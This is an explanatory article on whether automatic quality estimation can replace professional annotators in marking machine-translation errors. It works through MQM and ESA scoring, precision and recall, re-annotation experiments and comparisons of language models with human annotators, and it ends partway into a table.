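# Can automatic quality estimation replace human annotators in finding translation errors?

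## How people and programs mark translation errors

Machine translation evaluation means judging how well a computer has translated a text. Developers need it to compare systems and to decide whether a new version is good enough to replace the old one. The method they trust most is to have professional translators read the translation against the source and mark the errors. This is slow and expensive, so researchers have also built automatic raters, which are programs that score a translation, mark its errors, or do both. Some automatic raters compare the translation with a reference, a human translation of the same text. Others use only the source text and the translation, an approach called quality estimation.

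*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) compared professional annotators with automatic programs on translated news texts and found that the professionals had marked 2.7 times as many errors. The programs may have missed many real errors, but some of the professionals' extra marks might also be mistaken, because the ratio counts every mark, correct or not. Whether quality estimation can replace human annotators depends a good deal on how many of those extra marks are real errors.

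### Marking by hand

The professionals in that comparison used a protocol called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Two EU research projects developed MQM in the 2010s as a general catalogue of translation errors, and Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it to machine translation. They distrusted the usual human ratings at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where many of the raters were crowd workers who gave each sentence a single number. So they hired professional translators to annotate ten translations of each WMT 2020 test text, some by machines and some by people, from English into German and from Chinese into English. WMT's raters had ranked one of the human translations into German last of the ten, but the professionals ranked every human translation above the machine translations in both language pairs. From 2021,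 WMT used expert MQM annotations to test automatic raters.

An MQM annotator works through a document in segments, which can be anything from a sentence to several paragraphs. When annotators find an error, they highlight the wrong text (the error span) and assign it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Major errors may confuse or mislead the reader, while minor errors are noticeable but not misleading. Freitag and colleagues added a neutral severity for changes that only reflect the annotator's preference, and they told annotators to mark at most the five most severe errors in each segment.

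The annotator gives no overall score. A formula computes it from the marks:

score = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

A score of zero is perfect, and higher scores are worse. Neutral marks add nothing, and a segment too garbled to annotate gets 25 points, as much as five major errors. Punctuation that changes the meaning, like a missing comma in "Let's eat, grandma", counts as a major error and adds the full 5 points. Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 after trying values from 1 to 10, because it gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and telling them apart.

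For an example, take a gardening sentence from Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, in *Error Span Annotation*. The English source is "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted." A machine produced "Alle Kohlköpfe, Grünkohl, Schmalz sind verpflanzt", which means that all cabbages, kale and lard are transplanted. A strict MQM annotator might mark it like this:

| Marked span | Complaint | Category | Severity | Weight |
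|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohlköpfe | means cabbages, not collards | mistranslation | major | 5 |
| Schmalz | means lard, not chard | mistranslation | major | 5 |
| sind | describes a finished state; the source may mean a regular practice | mistranslation | minor | 1 |
| comma before Schmalz | a German list would normally have "und" here | punctuation | minor | 0.1 |

The score is 5 + 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 11.1, but the rules allow other scores too. A more lenient annotator would mark only the two wrong vegetables, for a score of 10. A third might count one of those two errors, "Kohlköpfe", as minor because collards and cabbages are closely related, which would lower the score to 6.

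Kocmi and colleagues used the sentence to illustrate Error Span Annotation (ESA), a lighter protocol they introduced in 2024. ESA annotators highlight error spans and grade them minor or major, but don't assign categories. If the translation leaves something out, they mark a "missing" tag at its end. Then, with the errors they have just marked in view, they set a slider between 0 and 100, where 33 means that some of the meaning is preserved and 66 means that most of it is. In a trial by Kocmi and colleagues, annotators typically took 34 seconds per segment under ESA and 49 under MQM.

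The ESA annotator gave the vegetable sentence 17 out of 100, much lower than a formula would. For its 2026 evaluation task, WMT (2026) converts lists of marked errors into scores on the same scale by subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. Two major errors would leave this sentence at 80. The annotator evidently saw that two of the three vegetables were wrong in a six-word sentence. Adding up penalties ignores length. Kocmi and colleagues point out that a text twice as long with twice the errors gets twice the penalty, although its quality is the same.

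WMT's 2026 human evaluation used ESA for 48 translation systems. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 error spans in the released data, 49.1% of them major. Because ESA has no error categories, the data don't show what kind of error each annotator had in mind.

### Three kinds of automatic rater

COMET and MetricX output a single number. Their developers take a pretrained language model and train it on human ratings from earlier WMT campaigns until it predicts the score that a person would give. For example, in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) started from a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3 and trained it on ratings from 2015 to 2023. This number can be used to rank translations, but it does not locate errors, so nobody can check how many the rater found.

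Other programs learn to mark error spans from human annotations. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) developed one of these, *xCOMET*, at the translation company Unbabel and several universities. It splits the translation into word pieces and labels each piece as fine, minor, major or critical. It then merges neighbouring pieces with error labels into one span, which takes the most severe of their labels. xCOMET also predicts scores directly and averages them with an MQM-style score computed from its spans, which has a weight of two ninths. GemSpanEval, the companion to MetricX-25, writes out a list of errors instead. A listed comma or article may occur several times in the translation, so the list may not show which occurrence is wrong. In the 2024 English–German data, 21% of the human error spans were not unique, and Juraska and colleagues trained the model to add the neighbouring words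 in such cases.

General-purpose language models can also mark translation errors by following instructions. In *GEMBA-MQM*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) gave GPT-4 a prompt modelled on the guidelines for human annotators, followed by three worked examples that stay the same for every language pair. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoMQM, a similar method that uses Google's PaLM-2. Its prompt contains examples from earlier human annotations, and it calculates the score with the MQM formula instead of asking the model for one. A recent system, FACET, runs GPT-4.1 mini over each translation in three passes. According to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), it then merges the results and declares a segment error-free if no errors remain.

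General language models and trained span markers overlap, because developers can fine-tune a general model on human annotations too. GemSpanEval and the AutoMQM variant that Riley and colleagues used are both fine-tuned this way.

The prompt alone can change the number of flags considerably. An early GEMBA prompt included a category for local conventions, such as currency and date formats, and 32% of all flags fell into this category when the prompt was used with GPT-3.5. In one example from Kocmi and Federmann, the model flagged the word "Euros" in a correct English translation of a Czech sentence about an admission price of 16.50 euros, perhaps because Czechia does not use the euro. When Kocmi and Federmann deleted the category, about half of these flags moved to other categories and the rest disappeared. The total over the same segments fell from 2.49 million to 2.11 million. A raw count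 of flags is therefore weak evidence of how many errors a program can recognise.

Raters also differ in whether they need a reference:

| Rater | Output | Human reference translation |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | score | required |
| CometKiwi, COMET's sibling | score | not used |
| MetricX-25 | score | optional |
| xCOMET | score and spans | optional |
| GemSpanEval | spans | optional |
| GEMBA-MQM | spans, from which a formula computes a score | not used |
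| AutoMQM | spans, from which a formula computes a score | optional |

CometKiwi and GEMBA-MQM always do quality estimation, which means they rate translations without a reference translation. The raters with an optional reference do quality estimation whenever they run without one. A reference helps, but only slightly for GemSpanEval. Juraska and colleagues report that its average overlap with human error spans was 19.5 out of 100 without a reference and 20.3 with one.

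The 2.7 figure applies to quality estimation in the strict sense, because Riley and colleagues ran both programs, GEMBA-MQM on GPT-4 and AutoMQM on a fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro, without reference translations. Both models date from 2023, so the figure describes an older generation of raters than the baselines WMT announced for 2026, which include GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Precision, recall and F1

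Researchers test a rater that marks errors by comparing its flags with a gold annotation, which is a human annotation that they treat as correct. A flag is a true positive if it matches a gold error and a false positive if it doesn't. A gold error without a matching flag is a missed error, or false negative.

Suppose the gold annotation of a segment contains five errors and a program raises three flags, two of which match gold errors. The program has two true positives, one false positive and three missed errors.

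- Precision is the share of the program's flags that the gold annotation confirms: 2/3, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of the gold errors that the program flagged: 2/5, or 40%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 50%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a program cannot get a good F1 by flagging only one glaring error per page or by flagging every word. Two spans marked for the same error rarely match exactly, and studies differ in how much overlap they require to count a match.

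They also differ in how they combine segments. One can pool the counts over the whole test set (micro-averaging) or compute the figures for each segment and then average them (macro-averaging). *Beyond Prompts* (2026) pools the counts, on the grounds that a per-segment average gives a segment with one error as much weight as a segment with ten and can make raters with low recall look better than they are.

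The number of flags a program raises limits its recall. In the toy segment, three flags could match at most three of the five gold errors, or 60%. Similarly, if each flag can match only one mark, a program that raises one flag for every 2.7 human marks cannot exceed 37% recall, even if every flag is correct. Low recall is therefore guaranteed when the gold annotator marks far more errors than the program flags, and a reader cannot tell from recall alone whether the program is missing real errors or the annotator is too strict.

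### The missing answer key

A gold annotation is only a record of what an annotator marked on a particular day, but all three measures treat it as the truth. WMT calls the human spans "ground-truth" on the page for its 2026 error-marking task. Riley and colleagues concede that a ground truth is hard to define in this field. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which presents a large set of English–Russian annotations, goes further and says that the quality of an annotation "cannot be objectively measured".

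Kocmi and colleagues compared how many errors four groups of people marked in the same English-to-German translations. Under ESA, bilingual annotators marked 0.45 errors per segment and translators marked 1.00. Under MQM, experienced professionals marked 0.53, while WMT's annotators had marked 3.37 in the same texts a year earlier. Both MQM groups were experienced, yet one marked more than six times as many errors as the other, a wider gap than the factor of 2.7 between people and programs. Measured against WMT's annotations as the gold standard, the other MQM group's recall could not have reached 16%. The two campaigns used different software and showed the documents in a different order, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

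Annotators are not very consistent with themselves either. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators repeat the task after two months, and the MQM annotators' marks from the two rounds overlapped in only about 30% of cases.

Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions. Under the rules of Freitag and colleagues, a matter of preference is neutral and carries no penalty. ESA's guidelines define a minor error as style, grammar or word choice that "could be better/more natural", which easily covers preferences. The AutoMQM prompt explicitly counts "purely subjective opinions" as minor errors. Annotators' habits also differ. Among the six who worked on the German translations for Freitag and colleagues, one used the category for awkward style freely and another hardly used it. For Chinese–English, the most lenient annotator gave an average score of 3.50 per segment and the strictest 6.27, although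 each had a similar share of every system's output.

A program can lack a human mark for several reasons. If a program flags only "Schmalz" in the vegetable sentence, its recall against the strict annotator's four marks is 25%. Of the three marks it misses, "Kohlköpfe" is a plain error. The comma looks like a spurious human mark, since the English has no "and" there either and the translation follows it. The complaint about "sind" depends on how one reads the English, and competent translators could disagree about it. Against the relaxed annotator, who marked only the two vegetables, the program's recall is 50%.

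The uncertainty also affects false positives. In some test sets, each translation contains one deliberately planted error, and only that error is labeled. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a rater that correctly flags another, accidental error in such a text gets a false positive, which makes its precision look worse than it is. Ordinary MQM data can produce the same effect on a small scale. Where annotators had to stop at five errors, a sixth error found by a program counts as a false positive.

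In the earlier segment with five gold errors and three flags, the unmatched flag might be a genuine error that the annotator overlooked, and one of the three "missed" errors might be only a preference. The corrected gold annotation would still have five errors, but the program would have found three of them instead of two. Its precision would rise from 67% to 100%, its recall from 40% to 60% and its F1 from 50% to 75%, even though its output had not changed. Someone would have to re-examine the individual marks to make these corrections.

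## What professionals do when they re-check an error list

Riley and colleagues paid professional translators to correct error marks that a person or a program had already made on translations, a procedure they call re-annotation. If most of the professionals' extra marks were mistakes, a second professional should delete a large share of them. If the programs had overlooked real errors, a professional who starts from a program's list should add many errors to it.

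### How the experiment worked

The texts were news articles from WMT's 2023 test data. The Chinese–English set had 247 source segments from 25 documents, each segment with 16 translations. The English–German set had 100 segments from 29 documents, each segment with 13 translations. One translation of each segment was by a human. Eight professionals worked on Chinese–English and ten on English–German, and all do MQM annotation regularly.

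Three professionals first annotated each translation from scratch. GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM also produced an error list for every machine translation. Then the same three professionals corrected the lists. For each document, one randomly chosen professional got their own list back, and the other two swapped theirs. In a separate draw, one of the three got the GEMBA-MQM list and another got the AutoMQM list.

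Each reviewer had already annotated the translation once before reviewing its error list. Reviewers did not know where a list came from, although some may have recognised their own marks. They could delete a mark, change its span, category or severity, or add new marks.

### Deletions and additions

The rates below are numbers of marks per 100 marks on the original list. Riley and colleagues calculated them for each reviewer and then averaged them across reviewers.

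| Language pair | Whose list | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | reviewer's own | 10.9 | 7.8 | 81.3 | 30.1 |
| Chinese–English | another person's | 25.3 | 12.8 | 61.9 | 59.2 |
| Chinese–English | automatic | 28.7 | 23.3 | 48.0 | 173.8 |
| English–German | reviewer's own | 10.2 | 6.4 | 83.4 | 41.0 |
| English–German | another person's | 20.9 | 11.7 | 67.3 | 54.6 |
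| English–German | automatic | 24.9 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 202.1 |

Reviewers deleted only slightly more marks from the automatic lists than from a colleague's, but they changed about twice as many. This suggests that the programs often found a real problem but got its extent, type or severity wrong. Some of these changes may have shortened spans. When Fernandes and colleagues tested the original AutoMQM, its spans averaged about five words, compared with about two in the human annotations. The version in this experiment had learned from WMT's human annotations of 2020 to 2022 and may have had less of this problem.

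Most notably, reviewers added 174 and 202 marks for every 100 on an automatic list. This result led Riley and colleagues to compare the total counts, which produced the 2.7 figure.

The percentages exaggerate the contrast, however, because the automatic lists were much shorter. There were about 270 human marks for every 100 automatic ones. In Chinese–English, reviewers added 59.2 marks per 100 to the human list, or about 160 to a list of 270, compared with 174 to the automatic list for the same amount of text. In English–German, they added 147 to the human list and 202 to the automatic one. Reviewers found many errors to add to every list, including their own.

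### Precision and recall from the edits

One can treat the corrected list as a gold annotation and calculate how good the original list was. Deleted marks are then false positives, added marks are missed errors, and marks that the reviewer kept or changed are true positives. For 100 automatic marks in Chinese–English, this gives:

precision = (100 − 28.7) / 100 = 71%

recall = 71.3 / (71.3 + 173.8) = 29%

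Riley and colleagues do not report precision or recall. The figures in this table are calculated from their averaged rates, so they are approximate. Pooled counts could give somewhat different values.

| Language pair | Whose list | Implied precision | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | reviewer's own | 89% | 75% |
| Chinese–English | another person's | 75% | 56% |
| Chinese–English | automatic | 71% | 29% |
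| English–German | reviewer's own | 90% | 69% |
| English–German | another person's | 79% | 59% |
| English–German | automatic | 75% | 27% |

The automatic raters were nearly as precise as a human annotator, within about 4 percentage points in both language pairs. Their recall was about half the human annotator's, 27 points lower in Chinese–English and 32 points lower in English–German.

Counting changed marks as correct is a lenient way to score the programs. If only unchanged marks count, automatic precision falls to 48% in both language pairs, and recall falls to 20% in Chinese–English and 17% in English–German. By the same strict standard, a human list has 62% precision and 46% recall in Chinese–English, and 67% precision and 50% recall in English–German.

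The calculation also assumes that every added mark is a real error, but no third person checked the additions. If they were false as often as first-pass human marks, judging by how many of those a colleague deleted, automatic recall would rise to 35% in Chinese–English and 32% in English–German. Human recall would also rise, to 63% and 65%, so the gap would stay about the same.

Some evidence suggests that the additions are not arbitrary. Riley and colleagues measured agreement between two separate groups of annotators before and after they reviewed human lists. They used character F1, which checks for each character whether both annotations include it in an error span and gives half credit if they disagree on severity. Agreement between two first passes was 0.306 in Chinese–English and 0.324 in English–German. It rose to 0.359 and 0.394 when one group had reviewed its own lists and the other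 had reviewed colleagues' lists. Random additions should not increase agreement between separate groups. These values are still far below 1, so many of the marks on a reviewed list remain one person's opinion.

### How much of the gap is false positives?

Applying the same deletion rates to the 2.7 ratio means removing from each side the share of marks that a second professional would delete. This again combines a ratio for the whole dataset with rates averaged over reviewers, so the last digit of the adjusted ratio means little.

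| Per 100 automatic marks | Chinese–English: human | Chinese–English: automatic | English–German: human | English–German: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on the original list | 270 | 100 | 270 | 100 |
| Deleted on review | 68 | 29 | 56 | 25 |
| Remaining | 202 | 71 | 214 | 75 |

The ratio of the remaining marks is about 2.8 in both language pairs, slightly higher than before. The human lists contain more false positives, but only because they are longer.

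In both language pairs, the humans made 170 more marks than the programs. Reviewers deleted 40 more human marks than program marks in Chinese–English and 32 more in English–German, which left surpluses of 130 and 138. By this test, about a fifth of the original surplus was marks that the humans should not have made, and about four fifths was errors that the programs missed.

Almost three quarters of the 270 human marks would have to be false for them to contain no more real errors than the 71 or 75 automatic marks that reviewers kept. Second professionals deleted 25% and 21% of the human marks.

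Those deletion rates depend on how careful the reviewers are, though. A reviewer in a hurry might accept a false mark because it is already there. Reviewers may also keep a mark they would never have made themselves, such as the complaint about "sind" in the vegetable sentence. The rates therefore show how often reviewers objected to a mark, but not whether they agreed with the marks they kept or were indifferent to them.

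### The planted errors

Riley and colleagues tested for the first of these problems by planting false errors in one document per language pair. In every segment of every translation, they marked a random stretch of one or two tokens (words or pieces of words) as a major error with a random category. They chose only stretches that none of the three human annotators had marked. To make the false errors less obvious, they mixed them into the list of the annotator who had marked the most errors in that document.

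Reviewers kept 12.8% of the fake errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German, although the researchers had expected them to keep almost none. Reviewers deleted 82.3% and 70.8%, respectively, and changed the rest.

A few people account for much of the reviewers' acceptance of planted errors. One English–German reviewer kept 78.8% of them, while the median reviewer for that language pair kept 13.5%. The Chinese–English median was 8.8%. A few planted errors may also have marked real errors that all three annotators had missed, although a random word or two would rarely do so.

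Reviewers leave some false marks in place, so their deletion rates understate the number of false positives. They also sometimes delete correct marks, which has the opposite effect. Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains a standard correction. In its example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey tested positive for HIV. The test detects about 94% of infections and gives a false positive in about 3% of uninfected people. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers the estimated share with HIV to 2.4%.

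Here the deletion plays the part of the positive test, and a false mark is the disease:

false share = (d − w) / (p − w)

In this formula, d is the deletion rate on the list, p is the deletion rate for planted errors, and w is the rate at which reviewers wrongly delete genuine errors. The experiment gives d and p directly. It does not give w, but the rate at which people deleted marks from their own lists can stand in for it, if one assumes that those marks were right and the reviewer simply had a change of mind. For the automatic lists in Chinese–English:

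false share = (28.7 − 10.9) / (82.3 − 10.9) = 25%

That assumption is probably too kind, since people reviewing their own work must catch some real slips. The opposite assumption is that reviewers never delete a genuine error, so that w is zero. The results under both assumptions are:

| List | Deleted | False share, w = own-list deletions | False share, w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, human | 25.3% | 20% | 31% |
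| Chinese–English, automatic | 28.7% | 25% | 35% |
| English–German, human | 20.9% | 18% | 30% |
| English–German, automatic | 24.9% | 24% | 35% |

The precision of the automatic raters would then be between 65% and 76%. It could fall outside this range, because someone who didn't mark the errors may delete genuine ones more often than the person who did, which would make w larger and the false share smaller.

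The choice of w doesn't affect the gap between people and programs if p and w are the same for both lists. The genuine share of a list is one minus the false share, or (p − d) / (p − w). Dividing the human share by the automatic share cancels p − w and leaves the human list's p − d divided by the automatic list's. This ratio is 57.0 / 53.6, or 1.06, in Chinese–English and 49.9 / 45.9, or 1.09, in English–German. Multiplying either ratio by 2.7 gives about 2.9, so the correction widens the gap a little.

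### Could reviewers have missed subtler mistakes?

Edwards and colleagues stress that the correction works only if the error rates carry over to the main data. That is doubtful here, because a planted error that marks a random, correct word as a major error is easier to reject than a real false positive, which usually has some plausible basis. The planted errors also came from a single document per language pair.

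An experiment outside translation suggests how large the difference can be. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits or similar slips, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Professional translators doing their usual job should do better, but the planted errors are probably more like wrong digits than debatable word choices.

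Even if reviewers were equally bad at spotting subtle false marks on both kinds of list, the ratio would not fall. Reviewers deleted more from the automatic lists, so the formula gives a value above 2.7 whenever p is the same for both. The ratio falls only if false marks made by humans are harder to spot than those made by programs.

Reviewers may well have caught false marks more easily on the automatic lists than on the human ones. A professional's unnecessary mark is often a matter of taste that another professional would tolerate, while a program is more likely to flag something that is plainly fine. But the difference would have to be very large to close the gap. Even if reviewers had caught every false mark on the automatic lists and never deleted a genuine error, they would have had to miss about two-thirds of the false marks on the human lists, and they did not know which lists were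 which. A moderate difference seems likely, and it would mean that more than a fifth of the surplus is false, but it is much harder to believe that nearly all of it is.

### The first list influences the final one

The starting list also affects what reviewers add. For every 100 automatic marks, the list had 245 marks after review in Chinese–English and 277 in English–German. A colleague's list for the same amount of text started at 270 marks and ended at about 361 in both language pairs. If reviewers had searched each translation exhaustively, the final lists should have been about equally long.

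For Chinese–English, annotators who typically marked 270 errors from scratch ended with only 245 when they started from an automatic list, even though the list already contained 71 usable marks and the annotators had seen the text before. They seem to have anchored on the list and stopped sooner because it was short.

The recall figures of 29% and 27% are probably too high, because the reviewed automatic lists are themselves incomplete. Measured against the longer lists, which have 361 marks, the automatic raters found at most 20% of the errors in Chinese–English and 21% in English–German. These lower figures are also uncertain, because false marks from a long starting list can remain after review.

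Anchoring can work in the other direction too. In an experiment by Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, ESA annotators who started from a GPT-4 list with 1.51 errors per segment ended up with 1.63, while annotators working alone marked only 0.45. GPT-4 marked over three times as many errors as the unaided annotators, on English–German data from the same year. The factor of 2.7 is therefore specific to professionals working under MQM and to the programs and settings that Riley and colleagues used.

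### One kind of text and two old raters

The experiment covers only news, and Riley and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers might behave differently with other texts. They also warn that the results may not apply to less experienced annotators. News translation has fewer specialised terms than a legal contract and less slang than a chat log, so the deletion rates and the recall gap need a new test before anyone applies them to such texts.

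The rates also combine the two automatic raters, so they can't show whether one missed many more errors than the other.

A bigger limitation is that the two raters are older models. On WMT's 2023 data for the same language pairs, *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) found that a newer model, Qwen3 235B, matched the recall of human annotators in Chinese–English and came within about seven points of it in English–German. But *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that, on most measures, newer models still agreed less with human annotators than the annotators did with each other.

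### Automatic lists as a first draft

A list that misses most errors can still be a useful place to start. Riley and colleagues compared annotations people made from scratch with annotations they made by correcting an automatic list. They scored both against lists made and reviewed by people other than the annotator being tested. No program had contributed to these lists, so an annotator could not score well just by copying the automatic marks.

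They measured agreement using character F1 and pairwise ranking agreement, which is the share of cases in which two annotations agree on whether the first translation in a pair is better, the second is better, or the two are equal.

| Language pair | Standard | Character F1: from scratch → automatic list | Ranking agreement: from scratch → automatic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | list reviewed by its own author | 0.337 → 0.337 | 0.528 → 0.530 |
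| Chinese–English | list reviewed by a colleague | 0.332 → 0.375 | 0.530 → 0.552 |
| English–German | list reviewed by its own author | 0.384 → 0.401 | 0.598 → 0.632 |
| English–German | list reviewed by a colleague | 0.368 → 0.428 | 0.579 → 0.630 |

Agreement improved in seven of the eight comparisons when annotators started from an automatic list, and did not change in the other. The gains were larger in English–German, where ranking agreement rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. Riley and colleagues conclude that automatic lists improve human annotations without adding to the cost of human annotation.

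However, the people who corrected automatic lists had already annotated the same translations from scratch, and the comparison used those first attempts as its baseline. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the text a second time.

Annotators who reviewed their own lists are a fairer comparison for those who started from an automatic list, because both groups were taking a second look. Measured against lists that a colleague had reviewed, the self-reviewers' character F1 was slightly lower than the other group's (0.348 against 0.375 in Chinese–English, and 0.412 against 0.428 in English–German). Their ranking agreement was about the same in Chinese–English (0.553 against 0.552) and slightly higher in English–German (0.641 against 0.630). The automatic list was thus about as useful for a second look as the annotator's own earlier list, despite being much shorter. Measuring how much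 it helps on a first look would require giving it to people who have never seen the translation.

The time savings were small, and familiarity with the text may explain part of them too. Correcting an automatic list took 12% less time than annotating from scratch in Chinese–English and 2% less in English–German. Reviewers still had to read the source and the translation in full and mark most of the errors themselves.

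## Precision and recall measured against a second annotator

The reviewers in the re-annotation experiment always worked from a list of marks, which influenced what they kept and added. Another kind of test avoids this by having two people annotate the same translation separately. Researchers treat one person's marks as the gold annotation and score the second person and the programs against it in the same way. A program with 30% recall looks poor on its own, but much better if a second professional reached only 35%.

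Perrella and colleagues made this comparison on MQM data. They first had to choose how to count matches, because existing methods rank the same programs very differently.

### How much overlap makes a match

Take the vegetable sentence again, "Alle Kohlköpfe, Grünkohl, Schmalz sind verpflanzt". Suppose the gold annotation marks "Kohlköpfe" and "Schmalz", and a program flags "Kohlköpfe" and "Schmalz sind". The program has found both errors, but its second flag is one word too long. Perrella and colleagues compare three rules for scoring such a case:

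- **Exact match** accepts a flag only if it begins and ends at the same characters as the gold mark. "Kohlköpfe" matches and "Schmalz sind" doesn't, so precision and recall are both 50%.
- **Partial overlap** accepts a flag that shares a minimum number of characters with a gold mark, often just one. Both flags match, so precision and recall are both 100%.
- **Partial overlap with partial credit** also accepts both flags, but a match earns credit according to how well the two spans coincide. For precision, the credit is the share of the flag that lies inside the gold mark. For recall, it is the share of the gold mark that the flag covers.

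"Schmalz" has 7 characters and "Schmalz sind" has 12, counting the space. Under partial credit, the program therefore gets:

precision = (1 + 7/12) / 2 = 79%

recall = (1 + 7/7) / 2 = 100%

All three rules pair each flag with at most one gold mark, using the pairing that gives the highest F1. If the gold annotation also marks "sind" as a separate error, the flag "Schmalz sind" overlaps two gold marks but counts for only one. Recall under partial credit then falls to (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 67%.

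Perrella and colleagues tested which scoring rules a program could exploit by lengthening every flag at both ends in the error lists of four language models. This makes the flags less accurate, so a sound measure should give them lower scores. Under partial overlap the scores rose, because a longer flag is more likely to touch a gold mark. Under exact match they fell almost to zero after a few extra characters, which seems too strict when people often disagree about where an error begins. Perrella and colleagues recommend partial credit, which lowered the scores without this collapse.

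### Why averaging by segment favours programs that flag less

The choice between pooling all the counts (micro-averaging) and averaging over segments (macro-averaging) matters even more. The share of segments with no gold errors ranges from 19% in the 2023 Chinese–English data to 77% in the 2024 English–Spanish data. In macro-averaging, a program by convention gets a perfect F1 for such a segment if it flags nothing and zero if it flags even one error.

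In a hypothetical set of ten segments, eight are clean and two contain five errors each. One program finds three of the five errors in each faulty segment, but also raises one false flag in each of four clean segments. Another program flags nothing.

| Program | F1 from pooled counts | F1 averaged over segments |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 6 of 10 errors, with 4 false flags | 60% | 55% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 80% |

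Perrella and colleagues produced the same effect with real error lists. As they randomly deleted more flags, the segment average rose and the pooled F1 fell. Deleting every flag that was the only one in its segment raised the segment average even further.

They also re-scored 13 raters on the two language pairs that WMT annotated with MQM in 2025. One version of AutoLQA, a rater from the translation software company Phrase, had a recall of only 5.8%, yet it ranked first with segment averages and last with pooled counts. Qwen3 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest recall, at 31.5%, and ranked first with pooled counts but tenth with segment averages. Averaging by segment can therefore hide the errors that a program misses.

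### Humans and language models on the same test

To compare language models with people, Perrella and colleagues used translations that three professionals had annotated separately. They took one annotation as gold and scored the other two and four language models against it. The models received instructions but no worked examples. They also received no reference translation, so this is a test of quality estimation. The figures below are precision and recall in percent, with partial credit and pooled counts. Annotators A and B each stand for a pool of several people.

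| Rater | English–German 2022 | English–Chinese 2022 | English–German 2023 | Chinese–English 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 42.7 / 44.6 | 29.9 / 25.5 | 38.0 / 35.5 | 40.2 / 39.5 |
| Annotator B | 39.2 / 43.6 | 36.0 / 25.7 | 39.0 / 37.5 | 44.6 / 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.6 / 29.8 | 34.3 / 21.6 | 38.9 / 27.8 | 48.8 / 33.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.6 / 38.9 | 28.9 / 30.9 | 31.2 / 30.4 | 40.1 / 39.5 |
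| gpt-oss 120B | 24.1 / 31.0 | 28.9 / 21.4 | 32.3 / 24.6 | 44.6 / 29.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.1 / 19.9 | 29.9 / 15.2 | 37.8 / 18.5 | 50.3 / 25.7 |

In Chinese–English, Qwen matched annotator A on precision and recall. Sonnet was more precise than either human, but its recall was about six points lower than theirs. In English–Chinese, Qwen had higher recall than both annotators, and its F1 of 29.9 was almost equal to the better annotator's 30.0.

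The humans were clearly ahead in English–German. In the 2022 data, their F1 scores were 41 and 44, against 31 for Sonnet, the best model. In the 2023 data, the lead was smaller, with 37 and 38 against 32.

Qwen's recall ranged from 83% to 121% of the average human recall on the same data, and Sonnet's from 67% to 86%. The older programs in the re-annotation experiment reached only about half. The two experiments define recall differently, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

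Shared habits may also explain part of the remaining human lead. Professionals who annotate for WMT have practised applying the same guidelines, so they will tend to agree on borderline cases that a newcomer would treat differently. A model that does not flag a debatable comma loses recall if the gold annotator happened to mark it, even if most readers would not care.

### Accepting a mark and reproducing it

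The human scores in this table are very low. In the 2023 data, each annotator reproduced only 36% to 40% of the gold marks. Yet in the experiment by Riley et al., which used texts from the same year and language pairs, reviewers deleted only about a quarter of a colleague's marks and kept or changed the rest.

A reviewer sees a mark and decides whether it is defensible, while an annotator working alone has to notice the problem, consider it worth marking and highlight roughly the same words. In the vegetable sentence, an annotator might never think of the debatable complaint about "sind", or might overlook "Kohlköpfe" but agree at once when a colleague points it out. In a comparison of separate annotations, both cases look the same, as a gold mark that the other person didn't make.

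In Chinese–English, reviewers accepted 75% of a colleague's marks, and separate annotators reproduced about 40%. If the two groups are comparable, professionals working alone mark only roughly 53% (40/75) of the errors they would accept from someone else. For English–German the figure is 46%. Both estimates are somewhat too low, because partial credit deducts points when two people mark the same error with different span boundaries.

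Oversight probably accounts for much of the loss, since the reviewers in the re-annotation experiment added many errors even to their own lists.

Neither rate measures correctness directly, but after the correction for planted errors, the estimated share of human marks that were genuine errors was much closer to the acceptance rate than to the other rate.

Scores against a second annotator are good for comparing raters, but they understate every rater's accuracy. Sonnet's precision in Chinese–English was 48.8%, while professionals scored 40% and 45% by the same measure. Other professionals accept most of what professionals mark, so Sonnet's score does not mean that half of its flags were wrong.

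### Newer models do not always flag less

Precision and recall together also reveal roughly how many flags a rater raised. Both count the same matches, which cancel out in the ratio of the two:

recall / precision = flags / gold marks

The 2.7 ratio from the re-annotation experiment corresponds to 0.37 flags per gold mark. Perrella and colleagues do not report such ratios, but their precision and recall figures give these estimates:

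| Rater | English–German 2022 | English–Chinese 2022 | English–German 2023 | Chinese–English 2023 |
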